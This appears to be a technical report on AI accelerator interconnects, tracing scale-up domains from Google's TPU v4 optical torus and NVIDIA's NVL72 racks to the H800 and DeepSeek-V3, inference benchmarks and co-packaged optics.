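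The basic unit was a rack of 64 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Copper cables connected each chip to its neighbours along the three dimensions. Fibres ran from the 96 connections on the six sides of the cube to 48 optical circuit switches. Inside each switch, movable mirrors reflected light from one fibre into another, so the signal stayed optical until it reached the destination rack. Each switch had 128 working ports and each cube used two of them, so the system could grow to 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips. Links between opposite sides closed each dimension into a ring, which made the network a three-dimensional torus.

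The optics, including modules, fibres and switches, made up less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power. Google estimated that an optical link was more than ten times as expensive as an electrical one, but most links were electrical. Only 96 of the 384 link ends on a cube's 64 chips led out of the rack, so three quarters of the bandwidth stayed on copper. The mirrors in the switches also needed very little power because they did not process the data.

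In return, Google accepted a network in which most chips could reach each other only through other chips. Such a network suits an all-reduce better than the exchanges between all chips in an MoE model. The bandwidth across the middle of the torus grows as N^(2/3) for N chips, so each chip's share in a full system is a quarter of its share in a single cube. Google could twist the torus by changing which cubes the mirrors connected, and this sped up exchanges between all chips by a factor of 1.31 to 1.63 in two of the smaller layouts. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *RailX*, still consider the torus too weak for MoE training, and note that the optical switches have too few ports for it to grow beyond 64 cubes.

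Google used the switches mainly for reliability. Each processor that served four TPUs might be unavailable up to 1% of the time, and a full system had about a thousand of these processors. One failure could block a large job if the cables were fixed, but the switches let Google run the job on any healthy cubes in the hall. Google could also use each new rack as soon as it arrived instead of waiting for the last one.

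Jouppi and colleagues also isolated the effect of the large domain by simulating the same chip, the TPU v4, in groups of eight connected to each other by InfiniBand, as in NVIDIA's clusters. An all-reduce took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, and an exchange between all chips took 1.2 to 2.4 times as long. Because communication was only part of each training step, they thought the whole job might slow down by as little as 10%.

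In MLPerf, the industry's standard set of training tests, TPU v4 on 4,096 chips was 1.15 times as fast as the A100 at training BERT, an early language model, and about 1.67 times as fast for an image classifier. These results are consistent with a modest advantage from the network, but the two chips differ in too many ways for the tests to isolate its effect.

Large language models accounted for only 31% of Google's training on TPU v4 in October 2022. BERT-type models took 26%, and recommendation models, which Google uses for advertising, search and YouTube, took 24%. Recommendation models also need exchanges between all chips, because their large lookup tables are spread over many of them. Only about 8% of jobs used 2,048 chips or more on a sample day in November 2022. Google had also developed the optical switches to improve its ordinary data centre network. Google, an AI company, paid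 for the first large optical scale-up domain, but it also had a lucrative business outside frontier training that could use one.

### The 256-GPU system that few customers wanted

NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022 with large language models in mind. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces DGX H100 ‘AI Infrastructure’ Systems* (2022) lists them first among its uses, ahead of recommendation systems, healthcare research and climate science. NVIDIA also planned a way to connect 32 of its eight-GPU servers through external NVLink switches, and recommended the resulting 256-GPU domain for training models with more than a trillion parameters.

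The servers stood too far apart for copper, so the links between them needed pluggable transceivers. FiberMall, which sells optical parts, counts 128 switch chips inside the servers and 36 outside. Only half of each GPU's NVLink bandwidth could leave its server, consistent with NVIDIA's total of 57.6 terabytes a second for the system, or 225 gigabytes a second per GPU. That was still 4.5 times what a GPU's InfiniBand connection could carry, and would have needed correspondingly more optics.

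Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) write in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that NVIDIA never shipped the system because of the cost of the transceivers. The Next Platform wrote that it had been available "in theory". FiberMall also blames the cost, and adds that some large customers doubted NVIDIA's claim that the system could train an MoE model with 400 billion parameters up to twice as fast. NVIDIA's standard design for H100 clusters, described in its *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, connects the servers with InfiniBand. Eos, a cluster NVIDIA built from the same generation of chips, also connects its servers this way, using 608 InfiniBand switches (LightCounting, 2024).

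NVIDIA tried the same size again with the DGX GH200, which had one CPU for every GPU. In a white paper, NVIDIA tested it on AI training, database searches and ranking the nodes of large graphs. According to Patel, Chu and Tseng, most customers who evaluated the chips thought they were too expensive because of the number of CPUs.

Customers could reasonably turn down the larger domain because eight-GPU servers were still improving. Patel and Nishball tested GPT-3 on 128 H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's software. Between January and December 2024, the same hardware went from 34% to 54% of its peak speed, partly because communication took up less of each chip, and training became 57% faster. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes training on as many as 12,288 GPUs, calls communication the major bottleneck. Its engineers overlapped much of it with computation and gained 6.2 percentage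 points over a baseline of 47.7% of peak speed.

By the spring of 2025, H100s in eight-GPU servers reached 54% of peak on Llama 3 405B, a dense model, even when 2,304 of them were used. Reaching full peak would have made training 1.85 times as fast, and communication accounted for only part of that gap. In 2022, then, training demand was large enough to lead NVIDIA to design an optical scale-up domain, but not to get customers to pay for one.

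### A rack with a copper spine

NVIDIA responded by moving the GPUs closer together. The GB200 NVL72, which it announced in March 2024, fits 72 GPUs into one rack, in 18 trays of four. Nine trays with two switch chips each sit between the GPU trays, and any GPU can reach any other through a single switch.

The links run through a copper spine at the back of the rack. Each cable carries 200 gigabits a second in one direction. Each GPU uses 36 cables to send and 36 to receive, so the rack has 5,184 cables.

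The switch chips also do some of the arithmetic. In an ordinary all-reduce around a ring, each GPU sends nearly twice the size of its block. In the NVL72, each GPU can send its block to the switches once, and the switches add the blocks and return the total. NVIDIA therefore lists 260 terabytes a second for an all-reduce, twice the 130 it lists for other traffic.

When NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the rack, he said that optics would have taken another 20 kilowatts (quoted in Patel and Nishball 2024, *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*). Patel, Chu and Tseng calculate that the rack would have needed 648 transceivers of 1.6 terabits a second, half at the GPUs and half at the switches. At 30 watts each, they would use 19.4 kilowatts. That is about 19 picojoules per bit, close to the 16 that Bernadskiy and colleagues give for scale-out links. The whole rack draws about 120 kilowatts,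 or 1.7 for each GPU with its share of the other parts, so the power saved by avoiding optics could run about 12 more GPUs.

Copper cut cost even more than it cut power use. At $850 each, the transceivers would have cost NVIDIA $550,800 per rack. If NVIDIA had added its usual gross margin of 75%, customers would have paid $2.2 million more for a rack that sells to the largest buyers for about $3.1 million. Feng and colleagues estimate that even with copper, the scale-up network accounts for about 30% of the rack's price. They subtract the price of the chips from the price of the rack, so their figure also includes the cabinet, cooling and power supply, and the network's actual share must be lower.

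Copper's short reach meant the GPUs had to be packed closely together, which made the rack harder to cool. A rack of air-cooled H100s usually draws no more than about 40 kilowatts, and SemiAnalysis gives 12 to 20 kilowatts as the standard in most data centres. The 72-GPU rack has three times the density of an H100 rack and requires liquid cooling, which many buildings did not have. Patel, Chu and Tseng expected most early customers to spread the 72 GPUs over two racks, as Meta did. This needs twice as many switch chips, 162 additional cables between the racks and about 10 kilowatts more power.

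NVIDIA also announced a version with 576 GPUs in one domain, with copper inside the racks and optical links to a second layer of switches. Patel, Chu and Tseng estimated that the extra parts would cost $9,700 per GPU, or $38,800 after NVIDIA's margin, and predicted that practically no one would buy it. As in 2022, the objection was the price of pluggable optics, though customers did want a larger domain if copper could provide it.

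The copper spine replaced the shorter connections inside eight-GPU servers, and every GPU kept its own optical connection to the scale-out network. Investors briefly thought the spine would hurt the makers of optical parts, which LightCounting called a panic over a misunderstanding.

### What the larger domain adds to training

NVIDIA advertised up to four times the speed of the H100 for training an MoE model with 1.8 trillion parameters, a claim that the cloud company DataCrunch repeats. Most of the difference comes from the chip. DataCrunch lists a peak of 2,500 trillion operations a second for the Blackwell GPU at 16-bit precision, against 989 for the H100. That ratio of about 2.5 leaves a factor of 1.6 that the chip's peak speed doesn't explain.

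That does not isolate the effect of the domain either, because the newer chip also has more than twice the memory bandwidth and NVLink is twice as fast. Newer software may have helped too. But chips seldom gain as much in practice as in peak speed, so the chip's real contribution could be less than 2.5 and the rest correspondingly larger.

Comparisons on the same chip avoid part of this difficulty. Google simulated domains of eight and 4,096 TPUs and found a benefit of perhaps only 10% for the models of 2022. NVIDIA claimed a gain of up to a factor of two for an MoE model on the 256-GPU system, also compared with eight-GPU domains. The two figures are compatible because MoE models send more traffic between arbitrary accelerators. But Google's figure comes from a simulation, NVIDIA's is a sales claim, and neither is for a 72-GPU domain.

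In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that no one had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72. Its software was immature, its copper spine kept failing even after long tests before delivery, and the tools for finding faults were poor. They expected these problems to ease by the end of the year, but companies were still training their frontier models on H100s, H200s (a version with more memory) and Google's TPUs. The 72-GPU domain therefore cannot account for any of the progress in frontier models up to the summer of 2025. On NVIDIA's hardware, that progress came from domains of eight GPUs.

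The rack's sales also don't measure how much customers valued the domain. Patel and Nishball estimate that owning and running an NVL72 costs about 1.6 times as much per GPU as an H100 server. A chip with 2.5 times the peak speed could justify that cost on its own. Some buyers also wanted the rack for inference, where a model's experts can be spread over all 72 GPUs.

Training runs shaped the NVL72, but less directly than the announcements implied. They gave NVIDIA the revenue and the reason to keep doubling its links, and by 2022 they had led it to plan for domains larger than one server. Copper, switch ports and the power a rack could take limited the domain to 72 GPUs.

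### The H800 and DeepSeek-V3

US export rules created something close to an experiment on bandwidth. In October 2022 the government restricted sales to China of chips that had high computing speed and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. NVIDIA also reduced the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, but AI training hardly uses it, so for AI, Chinese companies had the same processor as everyone else with less than half the scale-up bandwidth.

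DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. In one direction, each GPU could send 200 gigabytes a second over NVLink, of which about 160 were usable, and 50 over InfiniBand. The scale-up link was therefore four times as fast as the scale-out link, compared with nine times for an H100. If NVLink traffic took up 20% of each training step on an H100 and none of it overlapped with computing, the same program would take 25% longer on an H800.

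*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains how the company avoided such losses. Its engineers trained without tensor parallelism, which would have sent too much data over the slow NVLink. They used pipeline and expert parallelism instead, with a schedule called DualPipe that overlaps communication with computation.

DeepSeek also adapted the model to the network. It spread each layer's 256 experts evenly over eight servers, and each token went to eight experts. The software sent one copy of the token over InfiniBand to each server that held any of those experts, and NVLink carried it from there to the right GPUs. In the worst case, the eight experts would be on eight different servers, requiring eight copies. If experts were selected at random, a token would go to 5.3 servers on average. To reduce this traffic, the engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

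Forwarding data between the two networks occupied up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units, or about 15%. Some of that work would also have been necessary on an H100. The routing rule also means a token cannot always go to the experts that suit it best.

DeepSeek still used its chips reasonably well. The company says training took 250 billion operations per token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million GPU-hours for the whole process. Together, these figures imply about 370 trillion operations per second for each GPU, or 37% of the peak speed at 16-bit precision. Meta reached 41% when it trained Llama 3 405B on H100s with full NVLink, according to Patel and Nishball.

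The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, because it did much of its arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the chip's peak is twice as high. MoE models are also harder to run efficiently than dense ones like Llama, regardless of link speed. No one has published a run of DeepSeek-V3 on H100s that would show how much the slower NVLink reduced efficiency. But the loss cannot have been large enough to cancel the advantage of the MoE design, since DeepSeek-V3 needs only about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama 3 405B.

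Software can therefore make up for much of a twofold shortfall in scale-up bandwidth, at least in training and with very good engineers. The H800 does not show that software can replace a larger scale-up domain, because DeepSeek had the usual eight GPUs per server. DeepSeek's engineers did not consider their methods a lasting solution. They asked chip makers for dedicated circuits to move data, which would free the GPU's processing units for computing, and for hardware that treats scale-up and scale-out links as one network.

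Overlap also hides communication only when there is enough computation to run alongside it. Training usually has plenty because its batches are large. Generating text for a waiting user involves much less, and DeepSeek still used tensor parallelism in places for this work to reduce the delay.

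## 2025 to 2026: inference on large scale-up domains

NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks suit inference on large MoE models as well as training, so customers had a use for them in August 2025, even though no one had yet completed a large training run on one. In benchmarks from 2026, a GPU in such a rack produces up to about four times as many tokens as a similar GPU in an eight-GPU server. The advantage depends heavily on the model and on how fast each user's answer has to appear, and sometimes the eight-GPU server is the better buy.

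### Why memory limits token generation

To produce a token, an accelerator does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the token passes through. At 16-bit precision a parameter takes two bytes, so a server generating text for one user does about one operation for every byte it reads. A Blackwell GPU can do 2,500 trillion operations a second at this precision, while its memory delivers about 8 terabytes a second. It could therefore do about 310 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With a single user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

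Serving more users at once narrows the gap between the time spent reading parameters and the time spent on arithmetic. For a dense model, the two times are equal at about 310 users.

An MoE model needs many more users. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer. Each expert therefore gets one token in 32 on average, so it takes about 10,000 users to give each one 310 tokens. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts the key-value cache for an 8,192-token prompt at roughly 500 megabytes. Ten thousand such caches would fill 5 terabytes, but eight B200 GPUs have about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total.

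### Wide expert parallelism

On one eight-GPU server, each GPU holds 32 of R1's 256 experts per layer. An operator with eight such servers could run eight separate copies of the model, but each GPU would still hold 32 experts and read all of them at nearly every step. Wide expert parallelism instead spreads a single set of experts over all 64 GPUs, so that each holds only four.

Each GPU keeps its own copy of the rest of the model and serves its own users. It computes attention for their tokens without any communication, so tokens leave the GPU only to be processed by their experts.

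The table compares the two arrangements for 64 users per GPU. It assumes one byte per parameter, 192 gigabytes of memory per GPU and, following Patel and colleagues, about 30 billion parameters outside the experts.

| For each GPU | Experts over 8 GPUs | Experts over 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 32 | 4 |
| Tokens per expert in each step | 16 | 128 |
| Expert parameters | 80 GB | 10 GB |
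| Other parameters | 30 GB | 30 GB |
| Memory left for users' caches | 82 GB | 152 GB |
| Time to read all parameters once | 14 ms | 5 ms |

A GPU with four experts processing 128 tokens each does as much arithmetic as one with 32 experts processing 16 tokens each, but it reads only an eighth as many expert parameters. It also has nearly twice as much room for caches, so it can serve more users, which gives each expert still more tokens.

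Reading time falls by a factor of 2.75 rather than eight, because every GPU still reads its own copy of the other 30 billion parameters. Operators can also split those parameters using tensor parallelism in groups of eight, but this requires more communication.

The main overhead of wide expert parallelism is two all-to-all exchanges in every MoE layer, the dispatch and the combine. R1 has about 60 such layers, so each step involves about 120 exchanges. At 64 tokens per GPU, DeepSeek's formula gives a total exchange time of about 14.5 milliseconds per step over a network link of 50 gigabytes a second, and about 0.8 milliseconds over the NVLink of an NVL72. Wide expert parallelism saves 9 milliseconds of reading in this example. On the slower network, the exchanges would add more time than that unless the GPUs could compute during them.

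In early 2025, DeepSeek published the configuration it used to serve V3 and R1 on eight-GPU H800 servers. For token generation, it spread the experts over 144 GPUs in 18 servers, with two routed experts and the shared expert on each GPU. This left room for 32 duplicates of the busiest experts. Prompt processing ran on separate groups of 32 GPUs, with nine routed experts on each GPU. Users received about 20 tokens a second, so a step could take about 50 milliseconds, long enough for most of the communication to overlap with computation.

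Wide expert parallelism therefore doesn't require a large scale-up domain. A large domain matters when users want their tokens faster, because each step then has less computation to overlap with the exchanges. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind also serve their models with wide expert parallelism.

### 72-GPU racks against eight-GPU servers

SemiAnalysis launched a public inference benchmark called InferenceMAX in October 2025 and later renamed it InferenceX. It runs open models on many kinds of hardware, using software that anyone can inspect. Serving each user faster reduces the total number of tokens the same hardware can produce, so a fair comparison has to hold the speed per user constant.

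Comparing the GB200 NVL72 with the B200 server is a good way to isolate the effect of the scale-up domain, because both use the same Blackwell processor. The table comes from SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, which reports a run of 22 May 2026. The model ran at 4-bit precision with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each. Both systems processed prompts on separate GPUs and used multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them in one step. Each B200 GPU had an Ethernet link to other servers of 50 gigabytes a second, an eighteenth of its NVLink bandwidth.

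| Tokens/s per user | NVL72: tokens/s per GPU | B200 servers: tokens/s per GPU | Ratio | NVL72: cost per million tokens | B200 servers: cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 | $0.044 | $0.044 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 | $0.056 | $0.059 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 | $0.091 | $0.178 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 | $0.149 | $0.576 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 | $0.319 | $0.929 |
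| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 | $1.42 | $1.63 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 | $3.30 | $2.81 |

The rack's advantage is large only in the middle of the speed range, where it used wide expert parallelism. Its best configurations spread the experts over 32 GPUs at 91 and 164 tokens a second per user. Above 200 tokens a second they used only eight GPUs, as the B200 servers did over most of the range. Both systems used four GPUs at their slowest settings, which were 18 tokens a second for the rack and 21 for the B200 servers. The two systems performed about equally well when they spread the experts over the same number of GPUs, which is good evidence that the rack's larger scale-up domain caused the difference.

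At high speeds the batches are small. Four tokens can activate at most 32 of the 256 experts in a layer, so with expert parallelism some GPUs would be idle, and the messages are too short to use the full bandwidth of even the slower network. Patel and colleagues found that B300 servers connected by InfiniBand matched the GB300 NVL72 at these speeds. At low speeds the batches are probably so large that each expert has plenty of tokens without spreading the experts across more GPUs.

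The peak of 4.39 is less certain than the general pattern because it relies on interpolation. SemiAnalysis measured the rack at 91 and 164 tokens a second, where the advantage was about 1.8 and 2.3 times, but not at speeds in between.

The speed at which the rack has its greatest advantage also varies between tests. In February 2026 Patel and colleagues found the rack nearly three times as productive as B200 servers at 60 tokens a second and hardly any better at 130, though they used earlier software and possibly other settings. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives a third comparison, for newer GPUs and prompts of 8,000 tokens. At 95 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.052 on the GB300 NVL72 and $0.080 on B300 servers. At 167 tokens a second they cost $0.135 and $0.366, and at 240 the costs were nearly the same.

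How much this matters commercially depends on the speeds customers want. Patel and colleagues found that companies selling access to R1 typically served it at around 35 tokens a second, a speed at which the rack would save them almost nothing. But some customers pay a great deal for speed. Anthropic introduced a fast mode with Claude Opus 4.6 that was about 2.5 times as fast and cost 6 to 12 times as much.

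### Coding agents and newer models

Coding agents and chatbots send very different requests. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 393 recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent works in many short turns and resends the whole history each time. In tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. The server already has most of the input cached from earlier turns, so storing and finding caches becomes as important as computing.

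V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The next table shows results that SemiAnalysis published for its August 2026 version at 4-bit precision. The totals are much higher than for R1 because they include cached input.

| Tokens/s per user | GB300 NVL72: tokens/s per GPU | B300 server: tokens/s per GPU | Ratio | NVL72: cost per million tokens | B300: cost per million tokens |
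|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 88,840 | 21,708 | 4.1 | $0.007 | $0.029 |
| 155 | 20,218 | 6,876 | 2.9 | $0.032 | $0.091 |
| 220 | 5,755 | 3,781 | 1.5 | $0.112 | $0.166 |

SemiAnalysis estimates that the rack costs $2.31 per GPU-hour to own, against $2.26 for the B300 server, so nearly all of the rack's higher throughput goes toward lowering the cost of inference. But SemiAnalysis warns that costs are not fully comparable between systems that separate prompt processing from generation and systems that do not. Some of the rack's advantage may come from that separation rather than from its large scale-up domain.

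Software matters even more, and around 150 tokens a second it can determine whether the same hardware comes out ahead or behind. SemiAnalysis updates its results as engineers submit improvements. Another version of the same comparison, *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, lists a cost of $0.179 for the rack at 151 tokens a second and only $0.121 for the B300 server. In SemiAnalysis' comparison with B200 servers, the rack produced 6,914 tokens a second per GPU at a user speed of 159, about a third of the table's figure for nearly the same speed, while the B200 servers produced 7,947. The rack is far ahead at low speeds in all three versions.

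MiniMax M3, a smaller model, is a clearer counterexample. Its 432 billion parameters take up 216 gigabytes at four bits each, less than the memory of a single B300. Quilici and colleagues got their best results with only two B300s, and no configuration with expert parallelism was among the best for generation. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports that eight-GPU servers delivered more throughput per dollar than both kinds of NVL72. It attributes this to a bottleneck in the program that assigns requests to GPUs and a lack of well-tuned code for running this model with wide expert parallelism. Better software might narrow the gap, but linking 72 GPUs has little benefit for a model that runs well on two.

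Dense models have no experts to spread, so a larger domain can help them only through tensor parallelism, which becomes less efficient as it covers more GPUs.

Rack-scale systems do not always win on large models either. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and does not fit on one B200 server. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that AMD's MI355X, which AMD does not sell in a rack-scale domain, still beat the GB300 NVL72 on performance per dollar for requests that took 40 to 60 seconds. The MI355X has 1.5 times as much memory as a B200, so a large model fits on fewer of them. The two systems also ran different software, with AMD's own on the MI355X and an open-source program on the GB300 NVL72.

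More memory also helps the racks. SemiAnalysis found the GB300 NVL72 up to 2.83 times as productive as the GB200 NVL72 on V4 Pro, and credited its 50% extra memory, which makes room for a wider arrangement of the model. Both racks have 72 GPUs and the same NVLink bandwidth. NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs, and *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that it achieves up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 NVL72 on the AgentX sessions. Rubin doubles the NVLink bandwidth, but that could account for only a small part of such a gain. Inference on a 72-GPU domain can still improve a great deal without a larger domain.

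### What kind of network generation needs

NVIDIA now argues for NVLink mainly on the basis of inference. In 2022 it recommended its 256-GPU domain for training, but in a recent article it uses serving MoE models as its main example and adds that the same problem occurs in training. It reports up to 2.3 times as much decode throughput over NVLink as over off-the-shelf Ethernet. This figure is a vendor's best case, and one of the three models behind it was a simulation.

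In *Making Protocol Effects Explicit*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute the growth of scale-up domains to the memory that inference needs. They put communication at 32.4% of decode time for GLM-5.2, a large Chinese MoE model. If none of that communication overlaps with computation, infinitely fast links would make generation 1.48 times as fast.

"Fast" can describe a network with high bandwidth or one with short delays, and these call for different designs. In *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching for Scalable LLM Inference Decode*, Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues (2026) argue that delay matters much more than bandwidth for quick responses. They work at Salience Labs, an optical switching company, and at NVIDIA and Heidelberg University.

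The design relies on a regular pattern in token generation. Once an operator has chosen a model, a number of accelerators and a way to divide the work, the same groups of accelerators exchange data in the same order at every step. The choice of experts changes only the amount of data, because the usual software contacts every member of an expert group each time and reserves a fixed buffer for each. The network therefore doesn't need to route each packet separately. Optical circuit switches, which are too slow to change paths for each token, can set up the paths between accelerators when the operator installs the model and keep them for as long as it is in service.

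The time for one exchange is roughly

T = hλ + v / (pR),

where h is the number of rounds it takes, λ the delay per round, v the amount of data on the busiest connection, p the number of parallel links on that connection and R the bandwidth of each link. An accelerator has a limited number of ports. It can use a spare port for a shortcut to another accelerator, which lowers h, or for an extra link to an existing neighbour, which raises p. Shortcuts are worth more when messages are small. A planning program tries out combinations and picks the one with the shortest predicted time.

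The optical switch also lowers λ. An electronic switch takes about 300 nanoseconds to forward a packet, while light passes through an optical switch in about 10 nanoseconds. In a simulation of an all-reduce among 512 accelerators, blocks of up to 64 kilobytes took about 3.2 microseconds with optical switches and 5.2 microseconds with electronic ones. Each step of a model with 5 trillion parameters and 128 layers includes at least 128 all-reduces.

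Thürmer and colleagues modelled a domain of 576 accelerators similar to NVIDIA's Rubin, with 512 in use and 64 spare. Serving one user with a context of 5 million tokens, the 5-trillion-parameter model reached 698 tokens a second with optical switches and 458 with electronic ones. A second model, which had less cache to read, reached 1,277 with optical switches and 775 with electronic ones. The optical network also delivered up to 119% more tokens per unit of energy.

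The speed benefit shrank with more users. At 16 users, reading the caches took up most of each step for the first model, and the time saved on communication fell from 34% of the step to 7%.

In the electronic network used for comparison, the upper layer of switches had only a quarter of the capacity needed for full bandwidth. Providing full bandwidth would have taken 288 upper switches instead of 72 and shortened the exchanges by just 3.2%. A builder who cares only about fast responses could therefore leave out most of the 288 switches and lose very little speed.

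These results come from a simulation, and no one has built the network. The simulation leaves out random variation in accelerator speed, which would slow every exchange that must wait for the last participant. It also leaves out congestion in electronic switches, and including it would favour the optical design. Thürmer and colleagues do not estimate the cost of either network.

Their case is for a different kind of large domain and only partly supports smaller ones. With a context of 64,000 tokens and one or four users, the 5-trillion-parameter model ran fastest on 64 accelerators with electronic switches and on 128 with optical ones. Adding more accelerators slowed it down because the exchanges then had to cross a second layer of switches. An NVL72 is already large enough for the 64-accelerator setup. Larger domains were worthwhile for longer contexts or more users, when the model needed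 the extra memory.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the same hardware for training and generation. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the lab adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The lab then copies the new parameters to the GPUs that generate attempts, and the cycle repeats. Those GPUs are doing inference, even though the purpose is to train a model.

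Generation can take up most of the GPU time even when it involves less arithmetic. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But if generation runs at 10% of the GPUs' peak speed and learning runs at 40%, generation takes 57% of the time.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks gives labs a reason to buy large scale-up domains that neither ordinary chat nor the training methods of 2022 gave them. No user is waiting for the tokens, so a lab could generate them in large batches at low speeds, where the NVL72 has little advantage. But an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 67 minutes at 25 tokens a second and 17 minutes at 100, and the lab must either wait for the slowest attempts or train on ones from an older version of the model. In the May 2026 results for R1, raising the speed from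 25 to 100 tokens a second made each token 2.1 times as expensive on the NVL72 and 4 times as expensive on B200 servers.

NVIDIA explicitly sells to this market. *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* (Burke, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NVIDIA called agentic post-training, which includes reinforcement learning on such tasks, the central workload of the agentic era. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the main evidence, a tenfold gain in performance per watt over Blackwell on DeepSeek R1.

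A halt on frontier training would stop labs from generating attempts to train new models, but they could still generate answers for users. An NVL72 can do either job with the same links. Counting every rack that runs inference would overstate the demand that could survive a halt, because some of the tokens those racks generate are used for training.

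## 2025 to 2026: co-packaged optics reaches production

NVLink still runs over copper inside NVIDIA's racks. NVIDIA's first CPO products are switches for the scale-out network, and in November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 GPUs with them. But the market research firm TrendForce (2026) estimated in March that CPO would account for only about 0.5% of the optical modules in AI data centres that year. So far, the switches save a few percent of a cluster's power.

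### The limits of copper and pluggables

An electrical signal weakens as it travels along a cable, and faster signals lose more. Engineers measure the loss in decibels, and every 10 decibels cuts the power by a factor of ten. According to Astera Labs' *The 1.2-Meter Challenge*, a link between two chips with lanes of 224 gigabits a second (200 of data, the rest overhead) can tolerate a loss of about 40 decibels, which leaves the receiver with a ten-thousandth of the power sent. A thin cable 1.75 metres long loses nearly 18 decibels, and the rest has to cover the chip packages, circuit boards and connectors at both ends. A thicker cable would lose only 12.5 decibels, but it would take up more space, and an NVL72 rack already holds more than 5,000 cables.

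The Ethernet standards group, IEEE 802.3, has lowered its target reach for passive copper cable each time lane speed has increased. The target was at least 5 metres at 25 gigabits a second, 3 metres at 50 gigabits, and 2 metres at 100. At 200 gigabits a second it is at least 1 metre, according to Keysight's *Validation of Achieving 200 Gb/s Signaling per Electrical Lane*. Good circuits can exceed these targets. Semiconductor Engineering's *Achieving Reliable 2m+ DAC Connectivity For AI Scale Networks* reports that a test chip from Synopsys, which sells circuit designs, worked over more than 2 metres at 200 gigabits a second.

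The next doubling will be harder. A 200-gigabit lane sends about 100 billion symbols a second, each encoding two bits as one of four voltage levels. Doubling the symbol rate would greatly increase losses. Using six or eight levels would put them closer together, so noise could more easily turn one into another. For Rubin, NVIDIA avoided the problem by sending data in both directions over the same wire at the same time. This doubles the bandwidth of each wire without a faster signal, but NVIDIA can only do it once.

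Copper may last another generation. In their January 2026 analysis of CPO, Patel and colleagues expect that cables plugged directly into the chip package could make 400-gigabit lanes practical inside a rack, because the signal would no longer have to cross a circuit board. They call this co-packaged copper and consider it much simpler to make than CPO.

Space at the edge of the chip is also scarce. Memory takes up part of it, and Bernadskiy and colleagues count only two sides of a GPU as available for scale-up links. Patel and colleagues estimate that the SerDes that drive copper cables carry about 0.4 terabits a second per millimetre of edge. Circuits that only need to reach another chip in the same package can be far smaller, and carry about 1.8 terabits a second per millimetre through an ordinary package substrate and about 10 through an interposer, a layer of much finer wiring beneath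 the chips.

With pluggable transceivers, the chip has to drive a strong electrical signal to the front of the box. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the loss on this path at up to 22 decibels, compared with about 4 for CPO. That 18-decibel difference, a factor of 63, explains the "63X signal integrity" that NVIDIA (2025) advertises for its CPO switches. In one common type of transceiver, the processor that cleans up the weakened signal uses about half the module's power.

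Space is also a problem for scale-up links. Each Rubin GPU has 14.4 terabits a second of NVLink bandwidth in each direction, which would take nine 1.6-terabit transceivers. A tray with four GPUs would need 36.

Some engineers would rather improve pluggable optics than replace them with co-packaged optics (CPO). Linear pluggable optics leave out the processor and rely on the SerDes in the switch to compensate for the losses. APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) reports that Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the switch maker Arista, still preferred this approach in 2025, when most of the industry was showing CPO. Linear pluggables have not sold widely either.

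### From the switch chip to the fibre

In NVIDIA's first CPO switch, the Quantum-X, data leaves the switch chip over electrical lanes of 200 gigabits a second each and travels only millimetres to an optical engine, which is an electronic chip bonded to a photonic chip. A driver on the electronic chip produces a voltage strong enough to operate a modulator on the photonic chip. The modulator varies the brightness of a steady laser beam between four levels, matching the four voltage levels of the electrical signal. The light then enters a fibre. At the far end, a photodetector turns the light into a weak current, an amplifier converts the current to a voltage, and the receiving chip reads the data.

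CPO makers mainly use two kinds of modulator. A Mach-Zehnder modulator splits the laser beam between two paths and uses a voltage to change how fast light travels along them, so the two halves strengthen or cancel each other when they rejoin. A micro-ring modulator is a tiny loop beside the light's path that captures light of one wavelength. A voltage shifts that wavelength slightly, letting more or less of the beam continue past the loop.

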